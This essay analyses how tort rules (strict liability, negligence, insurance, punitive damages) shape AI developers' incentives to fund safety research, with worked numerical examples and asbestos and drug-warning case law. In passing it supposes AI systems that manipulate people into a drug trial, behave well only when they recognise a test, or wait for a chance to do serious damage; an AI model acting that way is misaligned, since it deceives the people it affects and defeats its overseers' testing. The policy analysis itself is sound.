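*Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) explains why it may not work for courts to declare anyone who fails to adopt a new technology negligent. In the paper's model, injurers, victims or both can adopt a technology that reduces the social cost of accidents, but a court cannot verify what adoption costs.

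Suppose everyone agrees that an existing safeguard would prevent $80 million of harm, but the developer says that installing it would ruin the product. The court should require the safeguard if its true cost is $5 million, but not if it is $90 million. A court that cannot tell which is true will make some developers install safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent, or let others avoid safeguards that are worth installing. A developer knows its own costs better than the court does, so under strict liability it would install the safeguard only if the cost were $5 million.

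Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni propose adjusting the standard of care to the technology a party has chosen. The court deliberately requires more or less care than would otherwise be ideal, depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm. This gives the court some influence over which technologies parties adopt without having to know their cost, but the care it requires is no longer ideal.

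A deliberately demanding standard could in theory reward research as well. Suppose a court counts the developer in the worked example as careful only if expected harm is no more than $20 million. Without the new safeguard, the developer must pay for all the harm, as it would under strict liability. With it, the developer pays nothing for the $20 million that remains. Its expected gain from research is:

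0.5 × (100 − 5) − 30 = 17.5

The developer would be willing to pay up to $47.5 million for a project worth $37.5 million to society, a difference of $10 million. It would at least do the research, but the standard is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of reasonable care because nobody can yet meet it.

In their 2013 draft, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommend strict liability when the injurer is the one who could adopt a technology that reduces expected harm, and negligence when the victim could. They reason that whoever can adopt the technology should bear the harm that remains. For misbehaviour that arises in training, this favours strict liability for developers. The answer is less clear for AI-assisted bank fraud, because banks can also invest in better ways to detect it.

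### A duty to do research

A court could remove much of the difference between the two rules by treating failure to do research as negligent. The project in the worked example costs $30 million and has an expected benefit of $37.5 million, so a reasonable developer would fund it. To reach that conclusion, the court has to estimate the project's cost and chance of success, the harm the safeguard would prevent, and the cost of installing it. It also has to judge the chance of success as it looked beforehand, which is difficult once someone has been hurt.

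A small error in estimating the project's chance of success can change the verdict. The project breaks even at a 40 per cent chance. Skipping it is negligent at 45 per cent, where the expected benefit is $33.75 million, but sensible at 35 per cent, where the benefit is $26.25 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much about a project nobody has tried. Weil argues that even small, unbiased errors in applying the Hand formula substantially distort how much care people take.

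The court must also decide how much research is enough. Suppose two teams propose projects that would run at the same time, each with an independent one-in-two chance of finding the same safeguard. Either project alone is worth funding. But once the developer has funded one, the other raises the chance of success only from 50 to 75 per cent. Its expected benefit is 0.25 × $75 million = $18.75 million, less than its $30 million cost. A court that looked at the second project in isolation would wrongly blame the developer for turning it down.

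Claimants must also prove causation, which in an ordinary American negligence case means showing that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Here the research had a 50 per cent chance of success and the safeguard would have prevented 80 per cent of the harm, so the chance that the research would have prevented any particular injury was 40 per cent. Because that is less than 50 per cent, every claimant could lose even after proving that the developer should have done the research.

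A court could instead award each claimant 40 per cent of the damages. A developer that did no research would then expect to pay $40 million, compared with $32.5 million if it did the research and installed any safeguard it found. It would gain $7.5 million by funding the project, the same amount as society would. In principle, a duty to do research can therefore work as well as strict liability, but the court would have to calculate the percentage as well as the other figures. If the court awarded full damages, a developer facing a $100 million bill might spend far more on research than it was worth, just to be safe from a mistaken verdict.

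Under strict liability, the developer has to make the same difficult estimates, but the court only has to decide who caused the harm and how large it was. If the developer misjudges a project's chances, it bears the cost.

For some AI failures, a duty to do research looks more practical than these difficulties suggest. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found partial remedies for ten kinds of measurable misbehaviour at an apparently low cost. If such an inexpensive search has worked on similar models, a court can reasonably ask why a developer did not try it. The evidence is much weaker for failures that nobody can measure, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, and an expert witness would have almost no basis for estimating the chance that research into them would succeed.

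Industry custom would be a poor guide for courts deciding how much research a developer should have done. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, points out that an industry of rational companies and customers may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because nobody has enough reason to find out whether it is worthwhile. If every developer neglects the same research question, a developer that neglects it is still following custom. Hemel therefore supports looking beyond custom when setting the standard of care. He also values the information that courts produce when they decide who was at fault. The whole industry could learn something about preventing accidents from a judgment that examined a neglected safeguard.

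Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ways to reduce risk. He says that van der Merwe and colleagues accept this point, though they disagree with much of his argument. The claim is plausible if, as he expects, courts ask only whether developers followed established practices. But negligence could still include a duty to do research, and courts could most easily start by requiring a cheap experiment on a danger the developer had already measured.

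### Narrowing, delaying or cancelling a release

Economists treat the decision to limit or cancel a release as a choice of activity level, which is how much a person or company does something rather than how carefully they do it. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) accounts for activity level by including both the benefits people get from what they do and the accidents that result.

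Suppose a wide release of the system in the worked example would be worth $150 million, all of which goes to the developer. The developer could instead restrict the system to a smaller group of customers it has checked, which would bring in $80 million and reduce the expected harm to $20 million.

| Decision, with no new safeguard | Value ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Value minus harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
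| Wide release | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Narrow release | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict liability, a developer receives the amount in the last column, so it chooses the narrow release, which is also best for society. Under negligence, a developer that only has to install known safeguards receives the full value of whatever it releases. It therefore chooses the wide release, which earns it $70 million more but raises expected harm to strangers by $80 million.

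The option of a narrow release also lowers the value of research. With the new safeguard, a wide release would be worth 150 − 20 − 5 = $125 million to society, which is $65 million better than the narrow release. The expected gain from research is now 0.5 × 65 − 30 = $2.5 million, down from $7.5 million. If the project cost $35 million, a strictly liable developer would skip it and keep the release narrow. That would be the right decision for a single year, though a safeguard that lasted several years could easily justify the expense. So strict liability does not always lead to research, because selling less is sometimes the cheapest response to a danger.

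Negligence would give developers a considerably better incentive to do research if courts treated a narrow release as part of reasonable care. A developer that must restrict an unsafe product has a commercial reason to make it safe, even if it never pays damages. Moving from a wide to a narrow release costs $70 million and prevents $80 million of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it under the Hand formula. The developer would then earn $80 million. If research found the safeguard, the developer could release the system widely without being negligent and earn $145 million after installation, which is $65 million more. Research would therefore be worth 0.5 × 65 − 30 = $2.5 million to the developer, the same as to society. The two values match exactly only because $20 million of harm remains in both cases.

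Much therefore depends on whether courts would examine the decision to release an AI system. Weil expects they would not, just as a court hearing a claim against an SUV driver would generally not ask whether the driver should have taken a lighter car.

The comparison is persuasive when a claimant argues that the developer should not have released the system at all. A court would then have to weigh the injuries against everything customers gained from the product, including benefits missing from the developer's accounts. In his barge decision, Hand took the usual approach of asking whether somebody should have been aboard, and he did not need to ask whether the cargo was worth moving.

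Weil's prediction is less convincing for restrictions on a release. A driver rarely writes down the reasons for taking the SUV, but an AI company may have test results, plans for a limited release and emails about which customers should get access. A claimant can also present a restriction as a specific precaution, such as checking customers' identities or withholding an agent's access to the internet. OpenAI already limits some requests from users it considers potentially high-risk. Once one company takes a precaution like that, why another did not is an ordinary negligence question.

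Delaying a release probably falls between restricting it and cancelling it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says he wants a developer that is not confident in a system to wait, perhaps for six months, until better tools exist for understanding how models work. A court could judge such a delay fairly easily if the tools were nearly ready. If nobody knew when the tools would arrive, a court would have little basis for saying how long a reasonable company should have waited.

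Strict liability avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the developer, but the developer relies on its own estimates of harm, which may be wrong. If the developer in the example thought a wide release would cause $50 million of harm, when the true figure was $100 million, it would expect to earn $100 million from that release. Even if it judged the narrow release correctly, it would expect only $60 million from it, so it would wrongly choose the wide release. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer may be more cautious than an optimistic developer.

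Strict liability can also discourage useful products when other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose the developer could collect only $90 million of the $150 million value of a wide release, and only $15 million of the $80 million value of a narrow one. After paying damages, it would lose $10 million on the wide release and $5 million on the narrow one, so it would cancel the product, even though a narrow release could have been worth $60 million to society. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes, while keeping the developer liable for the harm. Without such a subsidy, strict liability would prevent the injuries in this example by keeping a useful system off the market. The developer would also have little reason to fund the research, because success would bring it only 90 − 20 − 5 = $65 million, and a one-in-two chance of that is worth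 $32.5 million, barely more than the $30 million cost.

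## Economic models: when strict liability fails to pay for research

In the worked example, a strictly liable developer funded a $30 million research project with an even chance of finding a safeguard. The safeguard would cost $5 million and cut expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, so the developer's expected net gain from the project was $7.5 million. It gained because it would otherwise have paid for all the harm and because no rival could copy the safeguard. If either condition fails, the project can lose money.

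### Developers that cannot pay in full

Suppose the $100 million of expected harm is a 1 per cent chance of a single $10 billion disaster, and the developer owns $2 billion. It can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay $20 million in damages. A successful project would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2 per cent and the expected payment to $4 million. The developer's expected gain from research, in millions of dollars, is:

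0.5 × (20 − 4 − 5) − 30 = −24.5

The firm would pay at most $5.5 million for a project worth $37.5 million to society. It would need assets of about $8.1 billion for the project to break even.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled accidents caused by people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) points out that such people take too little care and also engage in the dangerous activity too often. A developer's choice between a wide and a narrow release illustrates the excess activity. The wide release brings in $150 million, which leaves $130 million after expected damages of $20 million. The narrow release brings in $80 million, which leaves $76 million after expected damages of $4 million. The developer therefore chooses the wide release, even though society would prefer the narrow one.

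The effect also depends on what the safeguard does, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) argues about precautions in general. If the new safeguard limited the disaster to $2 billion instead of making it less likely, the developer would still lose everything in a disaster, so it would save nothing by installing the safeguard, let alone by paying to discover it. Containment and emergency shutdown may well be safeguards of this kind.

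Limited assets can occasionally lead to too much precaution, because the money a company near bankruptcy spends on care would otherwise go to its victims, who in effect subsidize the precaution. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* shows that this can't happen when precaution only reduces the size of the harm. The effect is small in the example, where the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and the subsidy to a $30 million project is therefore worth at most $0.3 million.

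For safeguards that already exist, negligence may work better than strict liability when a developer has limited assets. Suppose a known safeguard costs $18 million and cuts the developer's expected payment from $20 million to $4 million. Under strict liability, the developer would not install it, because spending $18 million would save it only $16 million. If negligence law required the safeguard, the developer would install it to avoid the whole $20 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can instead work better when care costs money, as safety spending does. Neither result helps with a safeguard that nobody has found.

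Whether real AI developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to by raising money from investors. His figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a report of a much higher valuation. But the disaster that led to the judgment could also destroy the company's valuation, and a company that could pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay for a million deaths.

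A company's owners may have more to lose than its present assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs owners the company's future profits. If the example developer's future profits were worth another $8 billion to its owners, they would have $10 billion at stake, and the research would be worth $7.5 million again. However, a company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from a lawsuit takes less care, because safety spending brings that failure closer. Trout suspects that many AI start-ups are in this position.

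### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes using them to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can compensate them, but the deception suggests that the system could have done something much worse. Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well as the injuries.

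In the example, the developer leaves $8 billion of the disaster's harm unpaid. The disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected unpaid harm is $80 million. Suppose small accidents with the same cause have a 10 per cent chance each year. A punitive award of $800 million for a small accident would add $80 million to the developer's expected bill, bringing it to $100 million. If the safeguard prevented 80 per cent of both kinds of accident, the research would again be worth $7.5 million to the developer, ignoring the small accidents' own costs.

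For this to work, small accidents have to be much more common than disasters. If they were equally rare, the award would have to be $8 billion, four times what the developer owns. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that punitive damages could deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 small accidents for every disaster, but would probably not deter the most extreme risks if there were only ten. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage would cause few small accidents.

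Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the large ones. Suppose a $5 million filter stops nine out of ten small accidents and has no effect on the disaster. It saves the developer $72 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer buys it. The total expected bill is now $28 million, and research that would cut this by 80 per cent is no longer worth funding:

0.5 × (22.4 − 5) − 30 = −21.3

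The public faces the same disaster with fewer warnings. A court that understood what had happened would have to raise the award to $8 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This limit removes the reward for buying the filter. But the filter is the cheapest way to prevent the small accidents and does not reduce the larger risk, so the limit also removes the punitive damages and, with them, the developer's reason to do research.

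The law would have to change too, because American courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Courts would also need to estimate the probability of that disaster. If an expert persuaded the court that the chance was 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall from $800 million to $80 million.

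### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can replace a loss the developer couldn't pay with a premium it must pay every year. Suppose the law requires $8 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $2 billion. A premium that matched the insurer's expected loss would be $80 million. If the developer found the safeguard and the insurer cut the premium to $16 million, the developer would save $64 million on insurance and $16 million on its own expected losses. Research would again be worth $7.5 million. If the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, research would be worth −$24.5 million, the same as without insurance.

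The insurer therefore has to recognise a good safeguard without waiting for disasters. Claims records would hardly help, because ten years without a disaster are about 90 per cent likely at an annual risk of 1 per cent and about 98 per cent likely at 0.2 per cent. The insurer would have to study how accidents happen and inspect its customers, as nuclear insurers do.

Trout argues that insurers make this effort under fairly specific conditions. They do more when they have a few large policies rather than many small ones, and when they can't exclude disasters from the cover. Specialist insurers tend to do better, particularly mutuals, which the policyholders own. Competition can weaken the effort, because once one insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a cheaper policy. Trout also thinks strict liability suits insurance better than negligence does, because there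 is less to gain from legal manoeuvring. Under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry might even avoid research that would raise the standard its customers have to meet.

He would therefore require only the leading developers to carry insurance, with about $2 billion or more in cover for named catastrophes, and would stop them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. He expects little from a law that requires many companies to carry about $100 million each in cover and allows exclusions.

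Price is a serious obstacle. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Even at 6 per cent, $8 billion of cover would cost $480 million a year, more than three times the value of the whole product in the example. He suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them, and threatening to make insurers form a pool if they don't.

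Lawmakers could instead require developers to have enough assets to pay for the disaster, a remedy Shavell also considers. A $10 billion minimum would restore the incentive in the example without requiring insurers to understand AI. But it would also exclude every developer with fewer assets, including careful ones.

Insurance may be a poor source of money for the most ambitious research. Trout accepts that insurers cannot be expected to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. If the missing safeguard requires a different kind of system, somebody else will probably have to fund the research.

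### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance and a liability regime modelled on nuclear power. The regime would apply to events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable to victims, even if it had taken reasonable care, and the law would cap the total liability. Trout argues that the cap and the exclusive liability would keep premiums affordable and let insurers concentrate their money on one policyholder.

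Dari Mattiacci observes that a legal cap limits an injurer's incentive just as limited assets do. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability in practice, so a cap well above what developers could pay, backed by insurance, would be an improvement. He also claims that beyond a certain point, safety spending on extreme risks probably responds little to liability. If so, a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity without making them more careful.

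Trout offers no measurements for this claim, which depends on how much useful research remains to be done. In the example, a fully insured developer with a $9 billion cap would fund the $30 million project. If that were the only promising project, raising the cap would not lead to more research. But if the project cost $36 million, the developer would reject it under a $9 billion cap and fund it if liability covered the whole $10 billion. Lower activity is also not necessarily a loss, as the narrow release shows.

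The insurance behind the cap is another difficulty. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, a tenth of his illustrative cap. He expects the government to cover the losses that insurers can't. But according to his later article, the American government's schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge essentially flat rates, and a developer that pays a flat rate doesn't lower its premium by finding a safeguard.

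Weil objects that a nuclear-style cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can require it directly, but nobody can yet write such rules for frontier AI. Exclusive liability would also give a business that deploys an AI agent less reason to look for its own safeguards.

### Research that rivals can copy

Now suppose four developers each expect to cause $100 million of harm and can all pay in full. A $60 million project has an even chance of finding the safeguard, and anyone can copy it. Success would be worth $75 million for each system, so the project's expected benefit to society is $150 million. A developer that funded the project alone would receive only $37.5 million of this, so none funds it, even though society would gain $90 million after costs.

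A cheaper project can also go unfunded. If it cost $30 million, any one developer would gain $7.5 million by paying for it but $37.5 million if another developer paid, so each may wait for the others. Weil, the strongest advocate of strict liability for AI, accepts that developers will probably spend too little on safety research for this reason, even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Trout thinks the problem is worse for exploratory science than for small improvements to established methods.

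To make the $60 million project worthwhile for one developer, someone has to supply another $22.5 million on average. There are several ways to do this:

| Remedy | Arrangement that makes the project pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The government pays $22.5 million towards the project | Choosing projects that developers would not have funded anyway |
| Prize | The government pays $45 million if the project succeeds | Verifying that the safeguard works |
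| Shared research | Each developer pays $15 million | Each would rather let the others pay |
| Patent | Each of the three rivals pays a $15 million licence fee after a success | Detecting a rival's use of the method |
| Safety fund | A 15 per cent surcharge on all damages raises an average of $60 million a year | Raising the money before the accidents |

Weil favours subsidies, including prizes for major breakthroughs. A grant can support research with an uncertain result, but safety work is so closely tied to general AI progress that the government might pay for a more capable product instead. A prize pays only for success, so it works much better for jailbreaks and other problems with good tests than for the problem of models that behave well only because they detect a test.

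Shared research is cheap for each participant, but any two developers could profitably split the $60 million, so the other two have a reason to stay out. Competition law may also make the developers nervous about cooperating. Trout thinks a compulsory mutual insurer could solve both problems by making every member contribute and giving their cooperation on safety official approval.

With a patent, the inventor could in theory charge each rival up to $75 million, the amount the safeguard would save that rival. But if the safeguard were a training method, rivals could use it privately and leave little evidence in the finished product. Some might do without the safeguard if the fee were high. Rivals would have no reason to pay for a safeguard that protected only strangers unless the law made them liable for the harm or required them to use it.

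A research fund financed by damages could stay empty until after the disaster that the research should have prevented. If each of the four developers has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year, the industry will have one about every 25 years. Taking the fund's share out of compensation would leave victims with too little, while adding a surcharge would make developers pay for more than the harm they caused and might lead them to cancel useful products. Insurance premiums are a better source because they arrive every year. Trout suggests that the government could charge premiums for uninsurable AI risks and spend part of the proceeds on safety.

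Public money could also make strict liability less necessary. If the government paid for the research and published the safeguard, negligence law could require developers to install it. Public funding is probably the best alternative to strict liability where outsiders can do the research. It is weaker where the research needs a developer's unreleased models, and it doesn't address harm that occurs before the research succeeds.

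### Reasons not to look, and reasons to hide

Under a negligence rule, a developer can benefit from not testing its system. Strict liability removes that incentive, but some remedies for developers' lack of assets to cover damages restore it. A developer may avoid testing because the results could make its conduct look reckless, exposing it to punitive damages, or could raise its insurance premium.

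Strict liability also gives developers a reason to hide the cause of an accident. Suppose victims can identify the system that harmed them only from the developer's records of what its agents did. With good records, the developer expects to pay $100 million. Without them, victims can prove their cases for only 40 per cent of the harm, so it pays $40 million. Keeping no records saves $60 million, and research then becomes a bad investment:

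0.5 × (32 − 5) − 30 = −16.5

Trout regards this gap between reducing harm and reducing liability as the worst danger in relying on insurers, who may help their customers do whichever is cheaper. He cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who conceal damaging information. He also describes a lawsuit over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After damaging information about the operator and the manufacturer began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case settled abruptly.

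Lawmakers could require developers to keep records and let courts presume that a developer without them caused the harm. This would remove most of the $60 million saving. The presumption could also make a developer pay for an accident someone else caused, so courts would need a clear standard for adequate records.

Judging developers by hindsight is sometimes an attractive compromise between negligence and strict liability. A developer would be liable if somebody had found a safeguard by the time of the trial, even if nobody knew of it when the harm occurred. Calabresi and Klevorick suggested that such a rule might encourage research, but its effect depends on who else is looking for the safeguard.

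Suppose an outside laboratory has a chance q of finding the safeguard before the trial. A developer that does no research expects to pay 100q in damages, in millions of dollars. If it funds its own $30 million project before release, it installs the safeguard half the time and avoids liability. The other half of the time it remains exposed to the laboratory's discovery. If the two efforts are independent, its expected cost is:

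30 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100q

This is less than 100q only if q is above 65 per cent. The rule therefore encourages a developer to look for safeguards that someone else will probably find soon, but gives it no reason to work on problems that others have neglected.

Judging the developer by what is known at trial also discourages research after a release. If the developer found the safeguard between the accident and the trial, it would create the evidence that made it liable for $100 million. With an even chance of success, continuing the research would add $50 million to its expected liability. A court could ignore the defendant's own later discoveries, but they could still be used against its rivals, which would give the whole industry a reason to keep them secret.

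### Harm that nobody can trace

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who escape identification from those who can't pay, two groups that earlier writers often treated as one. The two problems need different remedies. If victims can trace only 40 per cent of an expected $100 million in harm, a court can multiply each award by 2.5 to restore the developer's expected liability to the full amount. That works when the harm consists of many small accidents. It fails when a developer with $2 billion causes a $10 billion disaster, because a $25 billion award would collect no more than a $10 billion one.

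Sometimes a claimant knows that one of several developers caused the harm but can't tell which. A court could divide the cost by market share, so that four equal developers each paid a quarter of the $400 million total. If one of them made only its own system safer, total harm would fall by $80 million but its own bill by just $20 million. Research would then be worth:

0.5 × (20 − 5) − 30 = −22.5

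If the developer gave the safeguard to its three rivals and they installed it, total harm would fall by $320 million and the developer's own liability by $80 million. The research would again be worth $7.5 million. Shared liability therefore gives developers an incentive to publish what they find, but only a weak one to improve a system in ways that others can't copy.

Experience with nuclear power suggests that shared liability may not be enough. Trout notes that since 1975 American plant operators have had to help pay for one another's largest accidents, but that they formed an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island. Because the contributions were due only after an accident, they may have been easy to ignore.

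For other harms, no one could sensibly be sued. Weil gives the example of election interference, where nobody would be entitled to sue. He also considers a company that publishes an advanced model and so helps its competitors catch up. Those competitors may then rush out careless products, but anyone those products harmed couldn't plausibly sue the first company.

### Races between developers

Suppose the $30 million research project would also delay the release by three months, giving a rival a 20 per cent chance of taking $50 million of the developer's profit. The delay would cost the developer $10 million on average, more than the $7.5 million it would gain from the research, so it releases without the safeguard. Society would lose much less from the delay, because most of the lost profit would go to the rival. Strict liability doesn't correct this even if it applies to every developer,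 since it makes them pay for injuries but not for the business they take from one another.

Trout considers the race for market share a bigger problem than limited assets. He expects competition to encourage research on failures that customers notice, such as false statements, but to discourage research on rare disasters. His evidence includes press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This suggests neglect, but we can't tell from it how much is due to racing and how much to spillovers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay when it finds a serious problem.

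Insurance priced at the expected loss wouldn't change the developer's calculation, because the profit from being first would be the same. Trout expects insurers to help only if they set conditions, such as refusing to cover any developer that skips certain tests. An insurer that covers several competitors has little reason to care which of them wins. But the conditions bind only developers that need the insurance. Weil warns that strict rules could encourage companies to move abroad, where a judgment may be hard to enforce if they have few assets in the country where the injuries occurred. A foreign rival could then release first and take the $50 million.

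## Court decisions on hazards nobody could have known: Beshada and the retreat from it

In economic models, developers can estimate the harm their systems will cause, even if the estimate is wrong. The makers of asbestos insulation told American courts that they had no such estimate, because nobody knew the insulation endangered the people who worked with it. Judges had to decide whether a company should pay for harm from a danger that nobody could have known about, and they disagreed partly over how liability would affect research. Some thought it would make companies look for hidden dangers, while others thought it would make them afraid to develop new products.

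The makers' argument is one version of the state-of-the-art defence. Terry (1991), in *State of the Art Evidence*, notes that lawyers use "state of the art" for an industry's usual practice, for the technology available to it, and for what anyone could have known about a product's risks. The asbestos makers' defence relied on the third meaning. A company that knew of a danger but had no feasible safer design makes a different argument, under the law of design defects.

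### Six asbestos cases

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered six lawsuits together. The plaintiffs included twenty-one pipefitters, eighteen employees of a power company and the widow of an electrician. They blamed asbestos for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and for mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s, but these diseases take so long to appear that the lawsuits came decades later. The workers said the products had carried no warning before the 1960s.

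The makers replied that American doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. Before that, they said, people thought asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed much more dust. The workers disputed this, and a federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s.

Before trial, the workers asked the judge to strike the defence, which meant ruling that the makers' ignorance would make no difference even if they could prove it. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the makers were telling the truth and struck the defence without a dissent. It therefore ruled on what asbestos makers would owe if they had been ignorant of the hazard, but did not find that they had been.

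New Jersey courts already had a test for such cases, taken from the legal scholar John Wade. A court assumes that the seller knew how dangerous the product was, which lawyers call imputing knowledge, and then asks whether selling it in that form would have been reasonable. The makers accepted the test but argued that it covered only knowledge that existed at the time of sale.

The court disagreed. It called the imputed knowledge a legal fiction, another way of saying that what the seller knew is irrelevant. It reasoned that a seller who says it could not have known is arguing that it was not at fault, which matters in negligence. Under strict liability, the only question was whether the product was safe, and the court considered insulation without a warning unsafe.

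The court compared warnings to seat belts. A car without belts probably does more good than harm, but it is still not reasonably safe, because belts would reduce the danger without making the car less useful. A warning also costs almost nothing. The makers objected that nobody can warn of something unknowable. The court answered that it was deciding who should pay once a product without a warning had made people ill, not ordering the makers to do the impossible.

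It also borrowed an argument from another scholar, Page Keeton. Strict liability already made a company pay for harm from a danger that only a genius could have discovered. Keeton saw no reason to excuse the company when the danger was just as great but even a genius would have missed it.

### Three reasons for making the companies pay

The court then gave three practical reasons for its rule. The first was that companies can spread losses by insuring against injuries and including the premium in their prices, so that the people who profit from a product and the people who use it share the cost. The makers said nobody can price an unpredicted danger, so premiums would rise for every industry. The court saw some truth in this, but thought higher premiums were much better than leaving the whole cost with the sick workers.

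The second reason was safety research. The makers argued that liability cannot prevent unforeseeable accidents. The court replied that they were wrongly treating scientific knowledge as independent of their own conduct, because it is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research". If companies had to pay for dangers they failed to discover, they would invest more in discovering them. The court relied on Calabresi and Hirschoff's idea that the loss should fall on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them.

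The third reason was that trials would be simpler. The court defined a danger as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the methods and tests of the time, even if none did. To argue over whether a danger was knowable, each side would need experts in the history of science to speculate about what was possible in, say, 1940. If the industry had spent too little on research in the 1930s, it would be unfair to excuse it for knowing too little in 1940, so the experts would also have to work out what a properly funded industry would have known by then. The court doubted that jurors could understand the question.

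The court cited no evidence for the research argument, the most original of the three. The argument also fitted the facts badly, since a judgment in 1982 could not make anyone test asbestos in 1935. At best, the rule could influence companies that were developing new products.

### Feldman and the grey teeth

The same court retreated from Beshada two years later in a case about the antibiotic Declomycin. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, gave her the drug at least seven times between late 1960, when she was eight or nine months old, and the end of 1963. Her teeth came through grey. Lederle Laboratories, the manufacturer, said nobody had known of this side effect when it wrote the drug's instructions.

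A danger can become known gradually, as Declomycin's did. In 1956 a researcher reported that tetracycline, the family of drugs to which Declomycin belongs, built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another found dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Feldman's expert said Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the early studies did not involve ordinary doses, and that a drug first sold in 1959 would take two and a half years to show its effect on a child's permanent teeth.

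On 16 November 1962 Lederle proposed to the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, that all its tetracyclines carry a warning. The regulator approved warnings for all of them except Declomycin, saying there was practically no clinical evidence against it. Eight doctors complained to the company in 1963, and it added the warning to Declomycin that December.

A jury found for Lederle, but in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) a unanimous court ordered a new trial because the company had kept selling the drug without a warning in 1963, when it clearly knew of the danger. But Schreiber, who wrote the opinion, also changed the rule. He wrote that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," and held that a company must warn of a danger that it knew about, or should have known about from information that was reasonably available or obtainable.

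This is a demanding version of the knowledge requirement. Schreiber held manufacturers to the standard of an expert in their field, who keeps up with the science and may have to run tests. Complaints from doctors or customers can count as knowledge even if no scientist has confirmed them. A company that learns of a danger after the sale may have to warn existing customers. The company must also prove that the information was not reasonably obtainable. Schreiber's reason was that the manufacturer is the expert, often does its own testing, and put the product on the market for profit.

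The court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances rather than overruling it, and remarked that the asbestos makers might have had early warnings from outside the scientific literature. Three of the justices who had joined the *Beshada* opinion also joined this one. Schreiber listed several scholars, including Wade, who had since criticised the reasoning in *Beshada*.

The two rules differ in how they treat research that was not worth doing. Under *Beshada*, a company must pay as though it had been fully informed, whatever the information would have cost. Under *Feldman*, it pays only if a reasonable expert would have obtained the information. A company therefore can't protect itself under *Feldman* by refusing to investigate. This removes the worst incentive in the economists' models, which arises when a court judges an injurer only by what it actually knew. But *Feldman* gives a company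 that has done the expected tests no reason to invent a better one.

### California

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a drug maker is not strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was scientifically unknowable when it distributed the drug. The court thought that companies would otherwise hesitate to develop new and improved products, for fear that later science would reveal dangers they could not have detected.

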